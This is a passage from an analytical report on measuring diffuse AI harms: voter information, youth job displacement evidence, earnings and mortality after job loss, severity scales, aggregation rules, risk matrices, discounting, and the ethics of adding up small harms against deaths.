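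Citations are another way to measure variety. In Gardner's data, local and regional news supplied 17% of citations, national news 10.8% and social media 6%. In October the AI products sharply cut their use of social media. That may well have been an improvement, but it shows that a few companies can, within weeks, change what many voters read.

### The case that the fears are overstated

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet most people saw few of them because demand, not supply, limited their reach. Later field evidence on persuasion mostly supports them. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument.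 Chen and colleagues found that chatbots posed no substantially greater threat than existing campaigns, though they expected this could change as more people used chatbots.

AI can also correct beliefs. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, about 13 times the effect of hidden persuasion in their own study. In the 2026 contest, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. A voter who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal may well learn more than one who watches an attack advert. The benefits are limited in the same way as the harms, because someone who believes a conspiracy theory has to agree to the conversation.

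The sceptics' evidence is strongest on deliberate persuasion over weeks or months. It has much less bearing on lost skill and lost variety, which could result from ordinary use that people are satisfied with, even if nobody is trying to persuade them. For example, evidence that chatbots rarely persuade people doesn't tell us whether people can still check an answer after five years of not having to.

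Researchers could test this directly by randomly offering some people a chatbot for a year and scoring everyone on all four indicators, counting gains as well as losses. But they would struggle to find a comparison group. About half of American adults already use chatbots, according to a Pew survey that McQue cites, and those who still don't are unlikely to be typical.

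## Measuring job loss and displacement

Statistics on jobs are much better than statistics on public knowledge. Most rich countries survey households every month, and tax offices record what people earn. This seems to make Case C, in which 2 million workers lose their jobs over five years, the easiest slow harm to measure, although ordinary job-loss figures capture only one of at least four meanings of "displacement".

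### Four meanings of displacement

| Quantity | Where researchers can find it | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | Layoff notices, employer surveys, payroll records | Weeks |
| Hires that never happen | Hiring rates, set against a trend or similar jobs | Months |
| Time out of work | Household surveys that ask how long people have been looking | Weeks, plus the length of the spell itself |
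| Lasting loss of earnings | Tax or social-security records that follow the same people | Five to twenty years |

The first row includes a laid-off accountant who finds an equally good job within a week and so suffers little harm, but it omits a graduate who never gets a first job. Nobody records a firm's decision not to advertise a job, so economists have to estimate how many people it would otherwise have hired.

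Some of these figures come out quickly. Canadian HR Reporter's *Canada's unemployment rate climbs to 6.7% as hiring stalls in October* (2026) appeared on November 6, less than a week after October ended, and noted that the share of jobseekers in long-term unemployment was still rising. But Canadian statisticians generally call unemployment long-term after 27 weeks, so someone who lost a job in early May could not be counted in that share until November. Lasting losses of earnings take much longer to measure, and no one can yet know how a layoff in 2026 will affect a worker's pay in 2040.

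### How researchers measure exposure

None of these statistics records whether AI caused a job loss. Most researchers therefore rank occupations by *exposure*, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with, and check whether the most exposed occupations have fared worse.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024) provides a widely used ranking of occupations by their exposure to language models, based on ratings of the tasks in a US government database. In one version of the score, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. If four of a bookkeeper's ten tasks meet the first test, four meet the second and two meet neither, the bookkeeper's exposure is (4 + ½ × 4) ÷ 10, or 0.6.

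A bookkeeper with a score of 0.6 could be replaced by AI or could use it to serve twice as many clients. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by looking at how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by type of work and by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Others measure adoption by firm. AI World describes a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum that covers 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. The study counts a firm as an adopter if it advertises for staff to integrate AI. Hiring of junior staff at adopting firms slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing.

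Exposure also doesn't show who would be hurt. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports a French ranking from late November in which women hold 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs, compared with 49.5% of all jobs. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are at the top. These workers' jobs might change, but the ranking doesn't measure job losses. Some would find other work much more easily than others, and Brookings mentions research by Manning and Aguirre that considers both exposure and ability to adapt.

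### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

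The 19% difference among young workers came from hiring and doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in others. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

The 19% may also overstate how many people are out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and five move from exposed jobs to the others. The exposed group, now 95, is 9.5% smaller than the other group, now 105, even though everyone still has a job.

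Critics have offered other explanations for the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, and *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that remote work gives employers less reason to hire young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations. In their main comparison, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for exposure to interest rates left this difference almost unchanged, and adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15.2 points.

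Education matters more. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9.1 points. With all three adjustments it was 8.0 points, with a 95% interval from a relative fall of about 19 points to a rise of 3. Graduates may have been struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the written, teachable knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs rather than estimates of what AI caused.

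Their best evidence on the mechanism is that young people's employment fell most where workers use AI to automate tasks, and did not fall in the same way where workers mainly use it as an aid. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

French data show a similar fall in hiring. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) combines administrative hiring records with a Banque de France survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in exposed jobs. But young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant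 difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

Hiring can fall sharply while employment stays the same. If a firm of 100 people usually replaces 20 leavers a year, and only 10 leave next year, it can halve its hiring without shrinking. Existing staff are no worse off unless they wanted to move, but half as many outsiders get in.

Canadian statisticians reached a more sceptical conclusion after using household surveys from 2006 to August 2026 to compare the latest six months with the six months before ChatGPT. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that they found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might more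 easily replace. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, so the fall may be due to firms hiring too many people during the pandemic.

The studies differ in ways that could explain much of this disagreement. The Canadian age group includes 15-year-olds looking for work in shops, while the American group is mostly people of graduate age. Statistics Canada also considered whether AI complements a job. Its survey covers workers at firms of every size, whereas ADP's sample contains few very small firms and an unusually large share of jobs exposed to AI. Canada also faced tariffs and abrupt changes in immigration.

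Even within Canada, the result depends on which statistic is used. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mostly because unemployed people were taking longer to find work. But rates of leaving a job had stayed about the same in more and less exposed occupations. In Sweden, researchers had records for the entire workforce up to June 2025. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports a 6.5% relative decline for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs, based on comparisons of people at the same employer. That is about a third of the American figure, though the Swedish data end a year earlier and the method is stricter.

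Together, these findings are decent evidence that young people in several countries are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but weak evidence of how much AI is responsible. Nobody has found anything like case C in the layoff figures, so an assessor who watched only layoffs would have concluded that nothing was happening.

### Asking employers

Governments can learn more about the causes of job loss by requiring employers to report them. In March 2025, New York State added a question about automation to the form that employers file before a large layoff. In the first months, none of the employers that filed notices attributed a layoff to automation.

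In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacant posts they had left unfilled. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

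The count of unfilled posts is the most useful part because the change so far is in hiring, but it would still miss posts that a growing company never created. Voluntary departures are another gap. CityNews Toronto mentions that Microsoft was offering buyouts to 60,000 employees, and people who accept such an offer have not been laid off in the usual legal sense. Employers also have reasons to misreport. A company might blame AI for cuts caused by its own overhiring, because this sounds better to investors, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

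### What losing a job does to people

Economists who study the harm of job loss usually look at mass layoffs. A person who is fired alone may have been ill or bad at the job, which could also explain low pay or poor health later. These explanations are less likely when an employer cuts a third of its workforce at once.

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) compared long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms with similar workers who kept their jobs. Five or more years after losing their jobs, the displaced workers still earned about 25% less a year than expected. Most had found new jobs, but at lower pay. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimated the total earnings loss over twenty years for American men laid off after at least three years with their employer. The present value of that loss was 1.4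 years of earlier pay if unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

Some displaced workers also die earlier. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked the earnings records of long-tenured male workers in Pennsylvania to death records. In the year after a mass layoff, the death rate of men who lost their jobs was 50–100% higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10–15% higher. If this increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

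*Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) found more mixed results after plant closures in Sweden. Men's death rate rose by 44% over the first four years, but the effect did not last, and women's overall death rate did not rise. Sweden's more generous welfare state may partly explain this, though the two countries and groups of workers differ in many other ways.

Most of the young people in the 2026 studies have not lost a long-held job, so research on graduates who enter a weak labour market may fit them better. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten.

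AI may also harm people who keep their jobs, in a way that none of the four quantities would capture. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) points out that people normally plan their spending around the income they expect over a lifetime, saving in good years and borrowing in bad ones. If AI makes careers hard to predict, people may save more and spend less out of caution, including many who are never out of work.

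### A group of 100,000

Suppose 100,000 people aged about 40, half of them women, lose jobs that pay $50,000 a year. Without the layoff, 0.3% of them would die in each of the first five years and 0.6% in each of the next fifteen. (For simplicity, the calculation ignores the gradual shrinking of the group.)

| Evidence | Effect applied to the group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish deaths | 44% more for four years, men only | 264 extra deaths |
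| Pennsylvania deaths, low | 50% more in year 1, then 10% more to year 20 | 1,170 extra deaths |
| Pennsylvania deaths, high | 100% more in year 1, then 15% more to year 20 | 1,830 extra deaths |
| US earnings, strong labour market | 1.4 years of pay | $7 billion lost |
| US earnings, weak labour market | 2.8 years of pay | $14 billion lost |

The Pennsylvania rows assume that women suffer the same effect as men. If women suffer none, the results halve. The rows also apply evidence about industrial workers in the 1980s to people who may do office work in the 2020s, so the true figure could easily fall outside the range. For 100,000 new graduates at the same salary, the Canadian pattern implies a much smaller loss of about $2.3 billion.

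Case C involves twenty times as many people. On the same assumptions, it would cause 5,300 to 36,600 extra deaths and cost $140 billion to $280 billion in lifetime earnings. It would match the 2,000 deaths from the attack in case A if just one displaced worker in a thousand died because of the job loss, although a coroner would see no sign that AI caused any of those deaths. When only one year's wages were counted, case C's losses came to $100 billion, short of OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions", but the upper estimate of lifetime losses would exceed it.

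Two studies have apparently contrary findings. Ruhm (2000), in *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?*, found that when a US state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, its death rate fell by about 0.5%. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2024), in *Lives vs. Livelihoods*, found a fall of similar size, lasting at least ten years, in places the Great Recession hit harder.

These effects can be large compared with the extra deaths among displaced workers. Suppose the 100,000 displaced workers live in a region with 20 million people, a labour force of 10 million and 180,000 deaths a year. Their layoffs would raise unemployment by one percentage point, which on these estimates would prevent 900 deaths in a year. The Pennsylvania estimates imply 150 to 300 extra deaths among the displaced in the first year.

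Both findings can be right because they describe different people. Finkelstein and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the fall in deaths to the elderly, few of whom had jobs to lose. Cleaner air seems to be an important reason for the fall, since everyone breathes less pollution when factories slow down and fewer trucks are on the road. But a company that replaces clerks with software may produce as much as before, so there is little reason to expect cleaner air. An assessor should not subtract the recession effect from AI-related deaths unless AI also reduces pollution or whatever else caused that effect.

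### Gross and net harm

*Gross harm* is the total loss to people who are worse off. *Net harm* is that total minus the gains to everyone else. The same change could be scored as a catastrophe using gross harm and as an improvement using net harm.

Suppose AI displaces 100,000 workers, who lose $100,000 each, and lowers prices enough to save 50 million people $200 each. Both totals are $10 billion, so the net loss is zero, even though each displaced worker has lost $100,000 and saved only $200.

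New jobs don't necessarily solve this either, since a company may hire a young engineer in one city after dismissing an older clerk in another. Income support reaches displaced workers, but taxpayers fund it. A government payment of $50,000 to each displaced worker would halve the workers' loss without making the country richer.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) explains that AI can replace workers, but can also make them more productive and so increase demand for labour. It concludes that existing studies cannot determine the total effect, though the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel et al., 2025) found that employment and sales grew at French firms after they adopted AI. Some of this growth may have come at the expense of competitors,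 and any job losses there would not appear in the adopters' figures.

Lower prices may also be slow to arrive. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Firms expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but they didn't expect to cut their prices significantly. If the firms are right, much of the early gain will go to owners, or perhaps to the remaining staff, rather than to customers.

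The case for scoring net harm is that almost every useful technology displaces someone. Electric light was bad for candlemakers, and it would have scored as a disaster on a scale that counted only their losses. One expert in the Delphi survey noted that a million engineers could lose a year's pay in a future that is good overall.

Scoring gross harm, without subtracting benefits, would match how frameworks treat attacks. No company subtracts the lives that AI saves in hospitals from the deaths in a chemical attack, so it seems inconsistent to subtract the benefits of cheap software from the harm of lost careers. Defenders of net scoring can fairly reply that the same automation produces both the savings and the layoffs, whereas an attack doesn't produce the medical benefits. That difference is a reason to count the gains when deciding whether to automate, but it doesn't show that displaced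 workers have suffered less.

The most defensible severity score therefore counts the losses that displaced people still bear after accounting for new jobs and income support, including lost earnings and early deaths. Assessors should publish the net effect beside it, with a separate estimate of who receives the gains. A government could then lower the severity of case C by compensating workers, but lower software prices would reduce it only to the extent that displaced workers benefited.

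## Putting sudden and gradual harms on one scale

Separate measures of courts, public knowledge and jobs can show whether each is getting worse, but a safety team can't use them to decide which of the following three cases should worry it most. In case A, an attack kills 2,000 people and does $5 billion of damage. In case B, a democracy of 50 million people falls from 0.80 to 0.60 on an index over ten years. In case C, 2 million workers each lose a year of work. Each method described so far can score at least one of these cases, but the methods rank them differently.

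### Scoring the three cases

Under California's SB 53, case A's 2,000 deaths are well over the threshold, but cases B and C don't count, so the law can't be used to compare them. The law also requires the model to "materially contribute" to the harm (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so case A wouldn't count either if the attackers had used a chatbot only to book their flights.

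On the Delphi scale that Saeri and colleagues gave to experts, case A is at level 4 of 5 for both deaths and damage. Case B is at level 3 if the decline counts as undermining democratic institutions, and at level 4 if it counts as their breakdown. Case C's $100 billion in lost wages is exactly at the threshold for level 5. If each worker lost $45,000 instead of $50,000, the total would be $90 billion, which falls in the gap between levels 4 and 5.

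Wisakanto and colleagues use a different scale with six Harm Severity Levels. They set the boundaries for deaths by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55), so each level covers a wider range than the one below. After rounding, the levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. They then chose matching amounts of other harms for each level. At most levels, one death corresponds to $10 million of damage or 300 people out of work for at least a year.

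Case A is at level 3 for deaths and level 2 for damage. Case C is also at level 3, which for unemployment covers 200,000 to 12 million people out of work. Two entries in the published table look like misprints. Level 4 for damage starts at $40 billion, although the pattern implies $400 billion. Level 5 for unemployment starts at 15,000 people, far below the start of level 4. An assessor who took these figures literally would move case C up to level 4 or 5.

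Case B has no row on this scale. It would score nothing for social disruption if citizens accepted the decline peacefully. But the table lists Brexit, a political change without a death toll, alongside the Iraq War as an example of level 4. By that analogy, case B could be worse than both other cases.

The remaining methods add up amounts of harm. On the earlier assumptions, case A is a loss of 560,000 WELLBYs and case C a loss of 1 million. In money, case A comes to $28.2 billion ($23.2 billion for the deaths and $5 billion in property damage), and case C comes to $100 billion in lost wages.

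| Method | A: attack | B: democratic decline | C: job losses | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over the threshold | Not covered | Not covered | A first |
| Delphi scale | 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 | C, then A, with B equal to A or last |
| Harm Severity Levels | 3 | No clear level | 3 | A and C tie |
| Direct deaths | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | A first |
| WELLBYs | 560,000 | Unknown | 1 million | C above A |
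| Money | $28.2 billion | No price | $100 billion | C above A |

Case C has a thousand times as many victims as case A, so, leaving aside the property damage, C is worse if a death counts for less than 1,000 lost years of work. A death equals 560 such years in the WELLBY calculation, 300 in the Harm Severity Levels, and 232 in the money calculation. It equals only two under the Delphi scale's thresholds for catastrophe, which are 1 million deaths or $100 billion. Someone who thinks case A is worse must either value a death at more than 1,000 lost years of work or refuse to add up the job losses.

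Case A has the most direct deaths, but Case C would have more total deaths if the count includes the earlier estimate of 5,300 to 36,600 premature deaths after the job losses.

The ranking also depends on the share of each harm attributable to AI. Suppose the attack would have been impossible without AI, but AI caused only a quarter of the job losses. Case C then falls to 250,000 WELLBYs or $25 billion, and case A is worse on both measures. Case C is worse than case A only if AI caused more than 56% of the job losses when harm is measured in WELLBYs, or more than 28% when it is measured in money.

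### Why the democratic decline has no number

There is no agreed way to convert a fall of 0.20 on a democracy index into deaths, dollars or points of life satisfaction. Under *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, analysts should put a price on an effect if they can, express it in numbers if they can't price it, and describe it in words if they can do neither. Case B could therefore appear as a number but not as a sum of money.

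Analysts can still work out how large case B would have to be to match another case. The UK government calls such a figure a *switching value*, the value an assumption would have to reach to change the decision. The $28.2 billion cost of case A comes to about $56 per person per year when spread over 50 million citizens and ten years. If citizens would pay more than that to keep their courts and elections as they were, case B is worse than case A in money terms.

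Measured in WELLBYs, Case B matches the attack if it lowers average life satisfaction by 0.0011 points over the ten years. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a survey of 100,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.012 points, more than ten times as large. An ordinary survey would therefore be too imprecise to show which case was worse.

Zero would still be a poor guess, because HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lists trust in institutions and the ability to influence decisions among the factors linked to wellbeing. A blank cell in the table therefore doesn't mean the harm is small, though case B isn't necessarily worse than the attack, since many citizens may not notice the decline.

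### Rules for combining scores

An *aggregation rule* turns scores on several kinds of harm into one score or ranking. Different rules can reverse the order of the three cases even when everyone agrees on the separate scores. In the Delphi scale's columns for physical harm, financial loss and democratic norms, case A scores 4, 4 and 1; case B scores 1, 1 and 4 on the harsher reading; and case C scores 1, 5 and 1.

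| Rule | A | B | C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest level | 4 | 4 | 5 | C |
| Average the levels | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | A |
| Average, with democracy counting double | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | A and B |
| Average, with levels renumbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 | 667 | 334 | 3,334 | C |

Taking the highest level assumes that the same level means the same thing in every column, so one badly chosen anchor can decide the result. Case C comes first here only because of the low threshold for catastrophic financial loss. The rule also ignores everything below the highest score. An attack that killed 2,000 people would score the same whether or not it also brought down an elected government.

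Averaging counts every column, but the weights need justification. In this example, doubling one weight moves case C from second place to last.

The last row shows a deeper problem with adding levels. This scale is *ordinal*, which means its levels are ranks, not amounts. Renumbering them 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 keeps their order but moves case C from well behind case A to far ahead of it. The scale gives no reason to prefer either set of numbers, so an average of levels depends on a choice that most assessors don't know they have made.

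Converting everything to one unit avoids this problem because the differences between amounts are meaningful. Every kind of harm needs an explicit exchange rate, and harms without one are usually left out of the total. Analysts must also choose whether the conversion is linear. HM Treasury recommends a linear conversion, in which every point of life satisfaction has the same value. Then, if one death is counted as a loss of 280 WELLBYs, it is equivalent to 2,800 people each losing a tenth of a point for a year.

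Finally, assessors can publish a profile, which lists each kind of harm without a total. Wisakanto and colleagues favour this because a single figure for a whole AI system hides how its risks differ and interact. They suggest grouping risks under six headings: social fabric, the economy, critical infrastructure, governance, the environment and public health.

A profile needs no exchange rates between harms, but it can rank two cases only if one is at least as bad as the other in every respect. No two of the three cases can be ranked this way. Anyone choosing between them will still have to weigh deaths against jobs and elections, perhaps without writing the weights down. A profile is more useful with a few switching values, so that readers can see which judgements would change the ranking.

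### Faults of risk matrices

Many organisations combine severity with likelihood in a *risk matrix*, a grid in which each cell has a colour or a priority level. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) says that risk matrices are popular because they are simple, use traffic-light colours and require little or no data.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzes the mathematics of risk matrices and finds that a typical one can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Such a matrix can put very different risks in the same cell and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

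The matrix that Wisakanto and colleagues provide for AI can produce this kind of error. It rates an almost certain loss of a year of work for 200,000 people at risk level 7 on a scale from 0 to 9, above a 0.9% chance of 3 million deaths, which it rates at level 6. By the scale's own rate of 300 unemployed people per death, the job losses are equivalent to about 670 deaths, roughly one-fortieth of the second risk's expected toll of 27,000.

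Such errors are most common when severe risks tend to be unlikely and milder ones likely. Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's result that a random ranking can then be better than the matrix's ranking. Suppose a matrix divides likelihood and impact, each measured from 0 to 1, into a low half and a high half, and suppose the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 for both is low on both scales and gets the lowest rating, although its likelihood times its impact is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.15 and an impact of 0.6 gets a higher rating because its impact is in the high half, but its product is only 0.09. The matrix makes the same error for every pair in which one risk is low on both scales and the other has a high impact.

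A list that combines slow harms already under way with rare catastrophes is likely to follow the same pattern. Where assessors have rough estimates of likelihood and severity, they can avoid the problem by multiplying those estimates directly and using the matrix only to display the results.

### An attempt to use only the order

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, try to rank AI harms without assuming how much worse one level of harm is than the next. They used 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each recording a type of harm and a group that suffered it. They then ranked nine groups by how serious it is when AI harms them, with artists and content creators at the bottom, workers fifth and the general public at the top. This ranking was only an illustration, and users can supply their own.

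For each type of harm, they plot the groups' ranks against their cumulative share of the annotations and measure the area under the curve. With nine groups, this simplifies to:

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − ½) ÷ 9

Political and economic harm had the highest score, 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73 each. Financial and business harm had the lowest, 0.51.

The formula shows that the method still has the problem it was meant to solve. An average of ranks treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from eighth to ninth. The score also depends on who suffers and not on how much they suffer. Case B would score 0.94 because it harms the general public, and case C 0.50 because it harms workers. A trivial annoyance to the general public would also score 0.94. Because the method uses each group's share of the annotations, a type of harm with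 three incidents can score as high as one with three thousand.

The method is stable when people disagree slightly about the order of the groups. When Vei and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the order of the harms barely changed. But when they allowed any order of groups, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. If an assessor put the general public last instead of first, case B's score would fall from 0.94 to 0.06. Ranks can record which of two harms a panel considers worse, but not by how much, so they can't show whether a million small harms exceed one large one.

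### How long to keep counting

The size of the harm in case B depends on how many years we count. Suppose the democracy index falls by 0.02 a year for ten years. We can measure the loss in *index-years*. A country that spends one year 0.10 below its starting level loses 0.10 index-years.

| Period counted | Fall by the end | Index-years lost | Discounted at 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
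| 10 years | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 20 years, with no recovery | 0.20 | 3.00 | 2.03 |
| 20 years, with recovery from year 10 at the same speed | 0 | 2.00 | 1.46 |

Without recovery, the loss over twenty years is twelve times the loss over five. Five years is also too short to show whether the decline is permanent. Permanence could be the difference between level 4 and level 5 on the Delphi scale, where "authoritarian lock-in" counts as catastrophic.

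Most assessments use short periods. The Delphi survey covered five years, and Wisakanto and colleagues suggest one or five years. The UK government's standard period for appraising regulations is ten years, although it uses 60 years for roads and railways and allows longer periods for vaccination programmes, nuclear waste and climate measures. A measure to protect democratic institutions is more like a vaccination programme than a typical regulation, because much of its benefit comes late.

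Analysts who use short windows also treat deaths and slow decline inconsistently. When someone dies in an attack, they count all 40 lost years of life, even if the window is five years long. For case B, they usually count only the years inside the window. If they assumed, as they do for a death, that the fall of 0.10 in the first five years would last until year 40, they would count a loss of 3.75 index-years instead of 0.25. This may be too pessimistic, since a country, unlike someone who has died, can recover. It is fairer to estimate how long each loss will last and count all of it.

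*Discounting* reduces the weight of later harms. The UK government uses a rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and lower rates after that. In the table, discounting cuts the twenty-year loss by about a third, so it matters much less than the choice of window. It matters more when a loss is permanent. A permanent fall of 0.20 adds up to an infinite loss without discounting, but to about 5 index-years at a constant 3.5%.

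The UK government discounts effects on health and life at only 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people grow richer. One could argue the same about a fair trial or an honest election. At 1.5%, the twenty-year loss in case B would be 2.53 index-years instead of 2.03. But the guidance applies the standard rate to everything except health and life, so using the lower rate for political rights would depart from it.

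Reversibility therefore affects severity through the harm's duration, so assessors don't need to score it separately. If case B has an even chance of recovery from year 10, the expected loss over twenty years is 2.5 index-years. Assessors also have reason to look beyond this average, because a government that controls the courts and the electoral authority may be able to prevent recovery.

### Harms that cause one another

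Job losses can make people distrust the government, distrust can help a politician who wants to weaken the courts, and weak courts can drive away investment and cause further job losses. If a separate team assesses each harm, several teams may count some of the same damage.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all harms have agreed prices. Case C does $100 billion of direct damage, and the anger it causes adds $30 billion to the damage from case B, bringing the total for B to $90 billion. The team studying jobs reports $130 billion, and the team studying democracy reports $90 billion. The sum is $220 billion, but the country has lost only $190 billion, because both teams have counted the same $30 billion.

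Neither team has made a mistake. If the government wants to know what it would gain by preventing the job losses, $130 billion is the right answer. If it wants to know the total damage, it should count each final loss once, wherever it came from, which gives $190 billion. Assessors need to say which of the two a score measures, and only scores of the second kind should go into a total.

The overlap between lost wages and WELLBYs in case C is easier to remove. The Scottish Government notes that moving from unemployment into work is associated with higher life satisfaction even after controlling for income. An analyst can therefore add lost wages to the part of the fall in satisfaction that income doesn't explain. If that part were half a point, case C would cost about £75 billion in wages and another £16 billion in wellbeing.

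Overlap also affects likelihoods, so the Delphi percentages can't simply be combined. Saeri and colleagues note that disinformation and the erosion of trust are linked, although their survey had to list risks under separate labels. When harms are this closely linked, it may be more sensible to assess a whole scenario, such as ten years of job losses and political decline together, than to score its parts and add the scores.

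### Many small losses against a few deaths

The totals so far are valid only if enough small losses can outweigh a death, which many philosophers deny. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait, but the shocks will continue.

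Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching. No viewer's complaint comes close to his, and no single person suffers all the viewers' losses. On this view, it's a mistake to add up the viewers' irritation and compare the total with Jones's pain.

Refusing ever to add up harms also has problems. If rescuers could save either one person from death or a thousand people from paralysis, most of us would think the numbers mattered. Philosophers such as Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have therefore defended *limited aggregation*, the view that smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough relative to it. On this view, a thousand cases of paralysis could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could.

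Those who add up harms without limit reply that people's ordinary choices don't fit this rule. Alastair Norcross (1997) notes that a lower speed limit would save lives, but most people accept some additional deaths so that millions of drivers can arrive a little sooner. Defenders of limited aggregation can answer that drivers share both the benefit and the risk, whereas Jones gets nothing from the broadcast.

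Another reply uses a series of comparisons. One death seems less bad than a large number of people losing both legs. That seems less bad than a much larger number losing one leg, and so on through broken bones and sprains to headaches. If each comparison is right and "worse than" carries over from one to the next, some number of headaches must be worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step fails, and it's hard to explain why a slightly milder injury should stop counting.

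Diffuse harms may also impose many small losses on the same people. If ten AI products each cost every household $100 a year, each household would be $10,000 poorer after ten years, but an assessor who examined one product at a time could dismiss each loss as trivial. Even on Scanlon's view, the comparison should include everything a person loses, so assessors should add up the losses within each life before deciding whether they are too small to count.

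The dispute affects the three cases differently. In case C, a year out of work is much worse than missing fifteen minutes of football, and a supporter of limited aggregation could reasonably consider it relevant to a death. In case B, many citizens may lose very little personally. If the decline consisted only of tiny losses, limited aggregation would say that it couldn't outweigh the attack, even in a country of a billion people. (Someone who thinks that an unfair election wrongs the whole society, over and above its members, would object to measuring it this way at all.)

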